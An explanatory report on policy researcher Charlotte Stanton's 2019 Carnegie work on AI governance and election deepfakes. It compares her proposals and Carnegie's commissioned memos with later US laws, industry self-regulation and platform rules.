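# Charlotte Stanton on how Silicon Valley and Washington should work together on AI policy

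## Charlotte Stanton and Carnegie's Silicon Valley office

Charlotte Stanton is a policy researcher who became the first director of the Silicon Valley office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington. In 2019 she published five short texts on artificial intelligence (AI), two alone and three with co-authors. In 2018 and 2019 she also took part in private meetings where technology companies and outside experts discussed how to protect the 2020 US presidential election from faked video and audio. Much of this work dealt with the practical difficulty that companies in California were building the technology and running the websites where fakes would spread, while Washington had the power to make law and the responsibility for national security.

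Stanton's background was in environmental policy as much as technology. According to her Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Charlotte Stanton*, she worked for the United Nations in Kenya before her academic career, and ran projects on four continents with partners in government, industry, research and the non-profit sector. While at the UN, she persuaded Ugandan government and UN officials to back a randomised controlled trial, which assigns a policy to some people or places by lot and compares them with the rest. It was the first such trial in the $3.4 billion portfolio of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and the results appeared in *Science*. She then took a doctorate at Stanford, where she co-authored five peer-reviewed articles in public policy, applied economics and sustainability science.

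She then held research posts at the University of California, Berkeley, where she studied the medium-term policy implications of AI, and at the Carnegie Institution for Science (which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment), where she studied whether California's climate measures worked. Her profile lists no jobs at a technology company or in the US government, so she arrived as an outsider to both of the groups she would work between. She did have experience getting officials and outside partners to agree on a project.

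### Why a foreign-policy institute went to California

The Carnegie Endowment is a think tank, an organisation that researches public policy and tries to influence it without holding office. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie set it up in 1910 with $10 million. Its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists 120 staff in more than twenty countries and six centres, in Washington, Brussels, Moscow, Beijing, Beirut and New Delhi. The staff write analysis, brief officials and host discussions, many of them closed to the public. William Burns, a former diplomat and then the Endowment's president, conceded in the same report that one can very rarely trace a significant change in policy to a single scholar or paper. His caution applies to any claim about Stanton's influence, including those the Endowment makes.

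Burns also wrote that Carnegie represents no national, political or private interest. It depends on gifts and grants, which made up about $28 million of its $46 million operating revenue in the year to June 2018. Donors that year included the US State Department, Cisco and Microsoft. Facebook, Google and Twitter, the companies with the most decisions to make about faked election videos, were not among them.

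Carnegie sought ties with Silicon Valley before it had an office there. In May 2016 Burns and his colleagues spent two days at Stanford for an invitation-only forum with Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the former secretaries of state Condoleezza Rice and Madeleine Albright. Burns compared the digital age with the nuclear age at the forum, according to Stanford FSI's *FSI Hosts Inaugural Carnegie Forum on Technology*. He said that scholars at Carnegie and Stanford had helped shape the response to nuclear proliferation, and that the new challenges required the same discipline.

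The comparison explains the ambition, but it also shows why Carnegie's usual location was a handicap. Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, so an institute that wanted to influence nuclear policy could do most of its work in capitals. Private companies were building AI and made many of the important decisions about it. Foreign governments also looked to Silicon Valley. A researcher at Carnegie's later California office, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), described two decades of visits there by officials who wanted to know which technologies might disrupt their economies. A permanent office, unlike a visit or a two-day forum, meant that company staff would already know someone at Carnegie when a problem came up.

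Carnegie's Silicon Valley office grew out of a programme in Washington. In July 2017, Katherine Charlet became the first director of a programme that would continue Carnegie's work on cyber policy and start work on AI and biotechnology, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). Charlet had spent the previous decade at the Defense Department and the White House, most recently as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Carnegie did not mention an office in California in the announcement. Stanton later became both director of the office and a fellow in Charlet's programme.

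Carnegie had opened its Silicon Valley office, or at least settled on it, by the end of 2018, though no source gives the opening date. The earliest dated evidence is a two-year, $2 million grant that the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian donor, awarded to Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative on 13 November 2018. The foundation's description of the grant, *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, refers to Carnegie's "new office in Silicon Valley". The Carnegie Endowment (2018) announced the grant three weeks after it was awarded.

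Its stated purpose is almost as thin. The nearest thing to a mission statement comes from the donor, the Hewlett Foundation, which wrote in an August 2019 entry under the same title, for a further $50,000, that the office would allow "a concerted approach to engaging different communities there". Carnegie described the general aim of its technology work more grandly in its 2018 annual report, as bridging the gap between innovation and policy. According to the report, Charlet worked closely with "teams" in Silicon Valley, Brussels, Beijing and New Delhi, but Silicon Valley is not on the list of centres and their directors. The office was evidently a small outpost of a Washington programme, without the standing of the centres in Brussels or Beijing.

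### What Stanton published

Her public texts on AI all date from 2019, and Carnegie published every one of them.

- 28 January: Stanton (2019), in *How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?*, explains in question-and-answer form how AI-made fake videos work and what governments could do about them. She wrote it alone.
- 15 May: Stanton (2019), in *Joining the Partnership on AI*, gives Carnegie's reasons for joining a non-profit body in which companies, civil society groups and researchers draw up voluntary practices for AI. She wrote this one alone too.
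- 5 August: Stanton, Lung and colleagues (2019), in *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics*, follow AI from raw data to finished product and compare how countries fare at each step. Stanton is the first of six authors.
- 2 October: Weber and Stanton (2019), in *The World Isn't Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, discuss how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Steven Weber, a Berkeley political scientist, is the first of the two authors.
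- 15 November: Stanton, Kadri and colleagues (2019), in *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media*, present four memos that Carnegie commissioned to brief the participants in its private meetings. Stanton is the first of five names on the byline.

Stanton is the sole author of two texts, which total roughly 1,500 words. The other texts, especially the November collection, require care in attributing opinions. Thomas Kadri, then a resident fellow at Yale Law School, signed the collection's legal memo, and David Danks and Jack Parker signed its memo on the ethical status of synthetic media. The introduction, which describes what the meetings achieved, is unsigned. Although Stanton is listed first in the collection's byline, its legal and ethical arguments belong to the people who signed the memos.

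The August article is a joint work in a fuller sense, and its list of authors is a small example of what the office was for. The list includes Charlet; Weber; Vivien Lung, who worked in Google's Trust and Safety division; and Minori Ito, a diplomat at Japan's foreign ministry. Stanton had found people from a company, a government and a university willing to sign the same text, although its subject required no concessions from any of them.

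According to the author's note to that article, Stanton still held her post on 5 August 2019. Her profile now states that she has left Carnegie but doesn't give a date. The words "Former Director" beside her name on the October and November texts do not show whether she had left by then, because Carnegie's website now attaches the same words to everything she wrote, including the piece from January. According to the profile, she also advises the AI for Good Foundation and teaches a summer course at Stanford's engineering school, but the profile is undated and may be years old.

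Her work drew little notice in the press. Two weeks after the deepfakes piece came out, the American political blog Hot Air reposted part of it as *How should countries tackle deepfakes?* (2019). A search found no quotations from her in the press. No interview, talk or public statement by her from after 2019 has turned up either, though some may well exist, and her texts from that year are a poor guide to what she thinks now. In a later Carnegie paper on deepfakes and the financial system, Bateman, who now helps to run the technology programme, thanked Stanton and the participants in the private meetings for giving the later work a starting point.

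The Carnegie Endowment's *Katherine Charlet* confirms that Charlet has left, and the OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal*, a speaker's biography, lists Blumenthal as a later director of the programme. In June 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced that it was opening what it described as a new West Coast office in Palo Alto, called Carnegie California. Its founding director was Ian Klaus, a specialist in cities and geopolitics, and its subjects ranged from technology governance to migration and climate change. The announcement did not mention Stanton's office, and no source explains whether the new office replaced the old one, revived it or was unrelated to it. Carnegie's website now files Stanton's deepfakes article under "Carnegie California", but the article is more than four years older than the Palo Alto office, and the label does not prove a connection.

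### Terms, and the mood of 2018 and 2019

Synthetic media, or deepfakes, are images, video or audio created or falsified with AI. Stanton explained in January 2019 that a learning algorithm typically takes example videos of an impersonator and of a target, and generates a new video in which the target moves and talks as the impersonator did. Manipulated media are images, video or audio falsified by other digital means, such as slowing down a genuine recording until the speaker sounds drunk.

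Stanton and Kadri defined synthetic media slightly differently in 2019. In her May statement, Stanton counted anything "created with AI", including the cloned voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that can destroy the ability to speak. Kadri, in the collection by Stanton and colleagues, counted only "digital falsifications". Both definitions depend on how the media was made, not on whether it does harm. Kadri described a fake video of Donald Trump that a Belgian political party made to start a debate about climate policy, and considered it valuable political speech. A rule against all synthetic media would cover that video and the patient's voice, but not a recording that had only been slowed down.

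A platform is a company that hosts and spreads what its users post, such as Facebook, YouTube or Twitter (now X). Self-regulation means rules that companies voluntarily write and enforce for themselves. It was almost the only kind of regulation available for faked election videos in the United States. Kadri argued that an outright ban on synthetic and manipulated media would violate the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields platforms from most liability for what users post and for what the platforms remove, with exceptions that include federal crimes and intellectual property. Kadri concluded that platforms would be "largely free to regulate digital falsifications however they wish". Anyone who wanted a faked video taken down before an election therefore had to persuade the companies. Maha Ibrahim, a venture capitalist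 and Carnegie trustee, doubted that self-regulation would be enough. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), she observed that social media companies were trying to police themselves, and warned of profound effects if society as a whole did not bring the abuse under control.

Think tanks call this kind of persuasion convening, which means bringing companies, experts and sometimes officials together, often in private, to work on a policy problem. Carnegie still presents it as a speciality, and its *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* credits the staff's reputation for discretion with enabling them to "convene rival actors in private, productive dialogue". Before Stanton's meetings, Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative had brought banks, regulators, insurers and national security officials together to agree on what each should do to protect the financial system.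 Privacy lets a company admit a weakness without revealing it to competitors or newspapers, but it also means that people outside the room cannot check who argued for what and must largely take the organiser's word for the results.

Discretion mattered in 2018 and 2019, when technology companies and Washington distrusted each other. Washington's distrust dated from the 2016 election, when Russian operatives used social media to influence American voters and the platforms, as Good Morning America reported, were neither able nor willing to confront the problem as it happened. Days after the election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the idea that fake news on the site had swayed it. In April 2018 he faced hostile questions in Congress about the company's handling of user data. The technology industry was suspicious of Washington too, most visibly in 2018, when Google employees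 protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. An older belief lay behind these disputes. Weber and Stanton traced it to the 1990s, when the internet was seen as a "policy-free zone" where technology would overwhelm or bypass the power of the state. They called the belief naive, were glad it had mostly gone, and said policymakers now had no excuse for leaving the technology sector to find its own way.

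## What Stanton asked companies, civil society and government to do

Nearly all of Stanton's own recommendations are in the two texts she wrote alone. She wanted technical experts, civil society and governments to develop safety standards for AI together. To limit the harm from deepfakes, she wanted governments to define which uses were unacceptable, help platforms warn one another about fakes, and pay for research on detection.

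### Cooperation on safety standards

In her May 2019 statement on joining the Partnership on AI, Stanton described AI safety as research and regulation that seek to make AI systems "reliably perform as desired". She wrote that technical experts, civil society and governments had to cooperate to create technical standards and governance mechanisms to reduce the risk of accidents, particularly as AI spread into critical military and energy systems. The Partnership already had the experts and civil society groups, and Carnegie would bring its experience of dealing with governments.

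Stanton made the argument in two sentences and left some of its premises unstated. One is that nobody has all the knowledge a good standard requires. An engineer may know how often a control system fails, while the grid operator knows which failures would black out a city. Another is that accidents in such systems hurt people who had no say in their design, which is a reason to involve more than the developers. Both premises are reasonable, but the argument also depends on parties with different interests reaching agreement and keeping to it, and Stanton gave no reason to expect that.

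Suppose the group agrees that AI for power grids needs six months of testing, and one supplier refuses to wait. Stanton did not say who would make the final decision, who would check on the supplier or what penalty, if any, it would face. "Governance mechanisms" could mean anything from a code of conduct to a licensing law. She could hardly be expected to settle this in a short membership announcement, but she did not settle it in her other solo text either.

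For synthetic media, she instead named journalists, civil society organisations and social media platforms. She did not include governments, although she had given them most of the work in her deepfakes article four months earlier. She was probably describing what the Partnership could do, which did not include making law.

### Defining unacceptable deepfakes

In the January article, Stanton proposed that countries define inappropriate uses of deepfakes. She reasoned that because people use the technology for good and bad purposes, society has to decide which uses are acceptable. That decision would also help social media companies police their platforms. A company that removes a fake video of a politician on its own judgement may be accused of taking sides. With a public definition, it could cite a rule it did not write. Stanton left open whether the definition should be a law or an informal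 norm, and whether platforms would have to follow it.

American lawmakers have come closest to her proposal on sexual images. The number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 during 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). Congress's first deepfakes law, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images, real or faked, shared without the subject's consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request, according to Federal Trade Commission guidance reprinted by the Hays Post (2026). The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, Newsroom America reported. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let the subjects of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them for $150,000 or more. The House has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE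 Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

The Take It Down Act goes further than Stanton proposed. She wanted a definition that would help platforms police themselves, while Congress set them a deadline and put them under a regulator. Enforcement is still uneven. Advocates complain that platforms remove posts inconsistently and expect that lawsuits will be needed to change this, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

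Political deepfakes, which worried Stanton more, have proved harder to legislate against. Axios counted 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026 and reported that there was no federal standard. Most of those states only require political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year.

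Courts have permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws. One California law would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. A federal judge ruled against it in August 2025 after a challenge by X Corp. and others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Hawaii's law used a definition based on harm, very similar to what Stanton proposed. It banned "materially deceptive media" that risked damaging a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. A judge found that the ban restricted constitutionally protected political speech, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Kadri had warned of this problem in 2019.

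Consent is an easier test to write into law than deception. A platform can find out whether a woman agreed to the publication of an intimate image by asking her, whereas deciding whether a video might change how people vote requires a political judgement. Lawmakers seem to recognise this, and Hawaii's replacement law forbids deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent.

The NO FAKES Act would apply the same test across the country by giving everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness, with exemptions for parody, news and documentaries. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised deepfakes could face penalties of up to $750,000 for each one. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), TikTok and YouTube support the bill, while the industry group NetChoice warns that platforms would remove lawful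 material to avoid the penalties.

Even a consent-based rule can be too broad. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against software that undresses people in photographs. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned the software but agreed with the company that the law was unconstitutional.

### Warning other platforms

Stanton's most original proposal was a deepfakes information sharing act, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. She wanted platforms to be able to warn each other about a malicious deepfake before it spread between them, and to warn news agencies before it reached the mainstream news. Watchdog groups outside government would also receive the information.

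She did not describe the procedure, but it might work like this. Staff at one platform find a recording in which a candidate appears to withdraw from a race, and confirm that it is fake. They warn the other platforms and send them a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that lets a computer recognise copies. The other platforms search for the recording and remove or label it under their own rules. A news editor who later comes across the clip already knows not to broadcast it as real, and a watchdog group can check whether the first platform was right.

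All of this has to happen quickly. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 23 people who work on the governance of synthetic media. One policymaker pointed out that if verification takes four days, the news has moved on and the fake has already had its effect.

The 2015 act addressed legal risks that might deter companies from warning each other about cyber threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Competitors who exchange information may break antitrust law, so Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats. It also protected companies from lawsuits over what they shared and exempted that information from federal and state disclosure rules. In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share. Sharing is voluntary, and much of it can be automated.

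The model fits deepfakes imperfectly. Companies share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, which is dangerous to anyone who visits it. But a fake video may be a fraud in one setting and a joke in another, so whoever receives a warning still has to judge the content. Companies also can't remove the personal information from a deepfake, because it depends on the person's face and voice.

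Stanton also departed from her model, the 2015 act, perhaps unintentionally. The act covers sharing with the federal government as well as between companies. She proposed sharing among platforms, news agencies and private watchdogs, and did not mention the government as a recipient. This difference matters more now than it did in 2019, because government contact with platforms has become the main obstacle to renewing the act.

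The act lapsed on 1 October 2025 as a government shutdown began (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins*, 2025). Congress has since extended it for short periods, including one to 30 September 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). It is now due to expire on 11 December. Thirty-five business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The House put one in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate left it out.

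Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. He wants Congress to make it illegal for the government to press platforms to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He objects to a federal agency's past efforts to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Those efforts have little to do with malicious websites but a good deal to do with faked videos of candidates, so a deepfakes act would probably meet the same resistance even if the government received none of the warnings.

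The effect of the legal protection is uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the act first lapsed. But he thought the legal uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing. Most platforms in 2019 would have been new to sharing warnings about deepfakes, so his account gives Stanton's proposal some support.

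A voluntary scheme also allows a platform to find a fake and not report it, and protection from lawsuits doesn't change that. Congress addressed a similar problem with cyber attacks in 2022, when it required certain organisations to report incidents and ransom payments because it wanted a more complete picture than voluntary sharing provided, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress never passed a deepfakes version of the act. Apart from an accord that technology companies signed before the 2024 elections, the nearest thing to Stanton's scheme is a technical standard that grew out of a 2020 initiative led by Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times*. It attaches to a file a signed record of its origin and edits, which platforms can read. This is useful, but it depends on the file's maker cooperating, which someone who wants to deceive voters has no reason to do,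 whereas Stanton's warnings would have covered fakes whose makers were hiding.

### Paying for detection

Stanton thought governments should at least fund the detection of deepfakes. She described an arms race between software that makes fakes and software that finds them, and wanted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to maintain or increase its funding. Investigators at the time looked for irregularities in breathing, pulse or blinking. For example, people usually blink more when they talk, but the subjects of deepfakes did not. Such clues stop working once the makers of fakes learn to correct them.

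Companies also tried to speed up the research. Facebook ran a Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for detection algorithms, and the Partnership on AI helped to govern it. The people Leibowicz interviewed several years later were disappointed. One, from a civil society group, was surprised at how little detection had improved since the contest. Another, from a media organisation, had concluded that deploying detectors at all would be unethical. These opinions do not measure how accurate detectors are, but many of the interviewees had worked on the problem for years. Most still wanted the research to continue, because they saw no better options than detection and records of origin.

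Their more basic objection was that even a perfect detector could show only that someone had used AI on a video, and an editor may only have corrected the colours. It could not show whether the video misled anyone, and it would miss media manipulated without AI. Stanton's proposals depend on each other more than she made clear, because a platform with an excellent detector still needs a definition of unacceptable use to decide what to remove.

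### What the Partnership on AI did

The Partnership took up definitions itself in February 2023, when it launched a voluntary framework for synthetic media. The framework offers guidance for companies that build the tools, people who create with them and platforms that distribute the results. Organisations that signed up had to publish an account of how they had applied it. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) analysed the first eleven accounts, which came from companies such as OpenAI and TikTok, two broadcasters, the human rights group WITNESS and the Partnership itself.

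The accounts are most useful where two organisations faced the same decision. The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. The Canadian broadcaster CBC considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences did not yet understand the technology. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, said it blocked misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency before customers could make them, so that platforms had less to catch later. Leibowicz and Cardona drew seven recommended practices from cases like these. Two of them are that toolmakers should build in signals of a file's origin and that creators should seek consent before imitating real people.

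The framework's weakness is that organisations chose what to write about. Some described a specific hard case, while others kept to general policy. Leibowicz and Cardona conceded that voluntary commitments alone would not get companies to document their difficult decisions, and they cited no company that had given up a profitable product because of the framework. By the time of the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), 18 organisations had submitted accounts, most recently Google, Meedan and Code for Africa. This wider participation does not show that any organisation changed its behaviour.

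Several of the people Leibowicz interviewed valued the Partnership as a place to try out rules before legislators adopted them. But one policymaker called voluntary commitments "all bogus", and an industry participant who had worked on such commitments thought they did not motivate any action. Leibowicz conducted the interviews for separate doctoral research at Oxford, but works for the Partnership and led both the framework and the Partnership's work on the detection contest. The criticism is more telling because the interviewer was sympathetic.

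Critics' more basic worry is that a company-funded body may help companies avoid binding rules. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership in 2016, and its corporate members still help fund it. Most of its more than 120 partners are civil society organisations, which pay no dues, and its board includes members from both companies and civil society. One civil society participant told Leibowicz that the Partnership had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, but "just enough distance" to remain useful.

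Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Access Now had also wanted the Partnership to support a ban on facial recognition that governments could use for mass surveillance. The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

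Leibowicz and Cardona later addressed the general charge that technology companies promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation, writing that "This is often true." They argued that governments had not kept pace with synthetic media, that organisations wanted guidance in the meantime, and that legislators could build on rules someone had already tested. Compulsory public accounts would also give outsiders something to hold companies to. The defence is fairly good for deepfakes, since dozens of states have passed laws and the framework evidently did not stop them. It does not answer Access Now on facial recognition, because the group wanted a ban and a body that includes the companies was unlikely to ask for one.

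### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary arrangement on AI safety in the United States is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between companies and the president dated 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is potentially a stricter check than the Partnership's, because an auditor may find things a company would leave out of its own account. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

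Some company leaders want law as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, for instance by backing rules that large companies can afford and small rivals cannot. Critics of voluntary bodies have nearly the opposite fear, that companies will escape the law altogether.

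Sacks's charge has some merit, because expensive tests would be easier for Anthropic than for a start-up. It is less persuasive against a power to block training, which would first affect the companies with the most advanced models. In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* suggested a more cynical reading, that companies could make sweeping proposals knowing Congress was unlikely to adopt them, and later claim to have given warning. A company that is serious about its proposal could accept the same terms by contract now, including an auditor it did not choose.

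## The private meetings on election deepfakes in 2018 and 2019

While Stanton was publishing proposals for laws, Carnegie was also meeting privately, in 2018 and 2019, with the companies that would have to deal with a faked election video in 2020. Company staff and outside experts discussed which fakes a platform should not accept and what it should do when it found one. No source gives the exact dates, the number of meetings or a list of participants.

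Accounts of the attendance differ. The introduction to the collection by Stanton and colleagues reports more than 100 experts from three dozen organisations. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, thanks Stanton and "more than three dozen" platform representatives, technologists and leading experts. Bateman may have meant a core group, or may have mistaken a count of organisations for a count of people.

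Neither account mentions government officials, and no source shows that any attended, so Carnegie's meetings seem to have connected the companies only with academics and other outside experts. Fortune (2019) reported a separate meeting at Facebook's headquarters on 4 September 2019, where Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft discussed election security with staff from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

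The four memos Carnegie commissioned for participants are the best guide to the agenda. Kadri wrote his to help platforms define improper falsifications. Megan Metzger, a researcher at Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator, wrote hers for a meeting on how to respond to them. The published versions may differ from what participants read. Carnegie dates the collection 15 November 2019, but Metzger cites a message from Jigsaw, a Google unit, dated 15 January 2020. Unless the later date is a mistake, someone revised her memo after publication.

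### What the law left to the companies

Kadri based his case against a general ban on a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that "falsity alone" does not put speech outside the First Amendment. He then went through the narrower laws a victim might use and found obstacles to all of them.

A candidate shown taking a bribe in a fake video could sue for defamation, which Kadri considered one of the more promising routes. But as a public figure, she would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the maker knew the video was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Copyright would help only if she owned the original footage, and the maker could still plead fair use. Many states give people a right to control the use of their likeness, but some limit it to commercial uses such as advertising. Some states had made it a crime to lie to influence an election, but courts had struck down most of those laws.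 The Federal Election Commission does not regulate whether campaign speech is true.

Even a strong legal claim might be useless in practice. The candidate would first have to find the maker, who might live abroad, and a lawsuit could bring the video more attention. She would probably also have to show that people reasonably believed it, because courts tend to treat an unbelievable fake as satire. She could do little of this in the last week of a campaign.

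In most cases she could not sue the platform either, because Section 230 left it free to delete the video, label it or do nothing. Carnegie had a good reason to start with the companies, since nobody else could act quickly.

### Which fakes are wrong

David Danks and Jack Parker, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a memo on how to judge synthetic and manipulated media ethically. They began with the interests of the people a fake affects, including a satirist's interest in free expression, a candidate's in her reputation, a voter's in accurate information, and the public's in being able to trust video. Danks and Parker thought fakes meant to influence the 2020 election would harm most of these interests. They concluded that platforms and others should treat such media as ethically problematic by default, and that anyone defending a particular fake should have to show that it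 served a more important interest.

A clear label lightens that burden but doesn't remove it, because people later struggle to remember what was fiction. The burden is also lighter if an edit leaves the main message true, as when someone changes the colour of a candidate's shirt.

This default is most open to dispute when applied to satire. Danks and Parker thought a satirist's interest was probably much weaker than the public's interest in knowing a candidate's real views, whereas Kadri praised the Belgian party's fake Trump video as valuable political speech. Danks and Parker's approach would have initially treated a similar video about the 2020 election as suspect. The two memos don't strictly contradict each other, because Danks and Parker stressed that they were writing about ethics and not law, but a platform with one set of rules still has to choose a default.

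Danks and Parker's test also depends on intent, which a moderator can rarely determine. A joke made for friends can mislead as many voters as a deliberate smear. They suggested that diverse groups assess both intent and content, which is sensible for a difficult case but probably too slow for a video that is already spreading.

### What happens to a million views

Metzger reviewed the evidence on what platforms could do. She distinguished between reducing the number of people who see a fake and making those who do less likely to believe it.

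Removing a fake stops people from seeing it on one platform, if the platform can also keep new copies off. Limits on sharing are less drastic. In a study of public WhatsApp groups, they slowed the spread of content by about a factor of ten, but the most viral messages could still reach everyone. Metzger found no public research on whether it helps to stop people from earning advertising money from fakes. Facebook claimed that downranking, in which an algorithm shows a post to fewer people, reduced a post's spread by about 80 percent.

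A website called Politics WatchDog posted a manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, on Facebook on 22 May 2019, according to PolitiFact (2019). Popular Information's *10 million fake views* reported that someone had slowed a real recording to about 75 percent of its original speed and altered the pitch, so that Pelosi seemed to slur her words. The video involved no AI. YouTube removed it, while Twitter left it up. Facebook took more than a day to label it as false and downrank it so that fewer people would see it, which Mark Zuckerberg admitted was too slow, according to Kern, in *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos*.

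A similar video might get one million views on Facebook if the company did nothing. If Facebook downranked it immediately and the 80 percent figure is right, it would get 200,000. If Facebook acted only after the video had 400,000 views, downranking could affect only the other 600,000, which would fall to 120,000. The total would be 520,000, a reduction of 48 percent instead of 80.

Copies on other platforms weaken the effect further. If those copies get 300,000 views, total views fall from 1.3 million to 820,000, a cut of 37 percent. The cut would be smaller still if people who missed the video on Facebook looked for it on YouTube.

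The real video also got most of its views early. The original post had 2.4 million views by Friday 24 May, according to Mother Jones (2019), and PolitiFact reported 2.8 million the following Monday. Downranking may explain the slowdown, but views of viral videos also slow without it. The 80 percent figure came from Facebook, and the public view counts aren't enough to confirm it.

Twitter had counted just 797 views of the slowed video on its site by the end of July, according to The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video* (2019). A different clip, edited to make Pelosi seem to stumble over her words, had 6.37 million views because Donald Trump had shared it.

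### Labels, and the ethics of responding

Metzger found that warnings generally work better before people watch a video than afterwards, and that their wording matters. In one study, a "rated false" warning reduced belief more than a "disputed" one did. Most of this research was about written misinformation, and she warned that video might be harder to correct because people remember images better than words.

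She found only two studies of labels on faked video. In one, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama. When the video revealed that it was fake, fewer viewers were unsure whether it was real, but the share who believed it stayed at about 16 percent. In the other, Jigsaw tested several kinds of warning. About 70 percent of people identified a video as fabricated when they had to click through a warning page first, compared with about 50 percent when the warning appeared in the video.

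In the example above, a warning page that Facebook added when it downranked the video would cover only the last 120,000 views on its site. The first 400,000 would have had no warning. If Jigsaw's result carried over, the viewer would still think the video was real in about 36,000 of the views with a warning.

In their memo on responses, Danks and Parker put most of the responsibility for dealing with deepfakes on platforms, because users know less and have done nothing wrong. They argued that a platform may remove a fake that gives false information about someone without their consent and is likely to cause that person significant harm. It should not remove a fake made with the subject's consent merely because it is fake. They also argued that a platform able to restore posts quickly should be more willing to remove them, since it can undo a mistaken removal but not the harm from a video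 that millions have watched. That is a good argument for acting early in the Pelosi case, though a satirist whose video was restored only after election day could reasonably object.

They disagreed with the platforms' existing practice of downranking fakes. They reasoned that if a fake is not harmful enough to justify removing it or limiting how people share it, it is unlikely to be harmful enough to justify hiding it in the feed. In their view, few cases fall in between, and a platform that tries to pick them out will catch too many or too few. This objection seems weak to me because downranking is a mild measure and should need less justification than a severe one.

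Anyone writing a playbook from these memos would have had to choose between Metzger's evidence that downranking works and Danks and Parker's advice against using it.

### What the companies did in 2020

Carnegie claimed that the meetings had produced a common understanding of the threat, definitions of "inappropriate" election media that "have informed platform content moderation policies", and playbooks of effective and ethical responses. The published collection contains neither the definitions nor the playbooks, so outsiders can only compare the companies' rules with the memos.

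Facebook announced its rule on 6 January 2020. The company would remove a video only if AI had produced it and the video would mislead an average person into thinking that someone had said something they hadn't. Two days later, Bickert told Congress that other manipulated videos could still go to fact-checkers (Bickert 2020, *Testimony of Monika Bickert*). If they rated a video false, Facebook would cover it with a warning and show it to fewer people. Asked about the Pelosi video, Bickert said that Facebook would not remove it under the new rule, according to Fox Business' *Facebook wouldn't take down edited Nancy Pelosi video under new 'deepfake' rules*.

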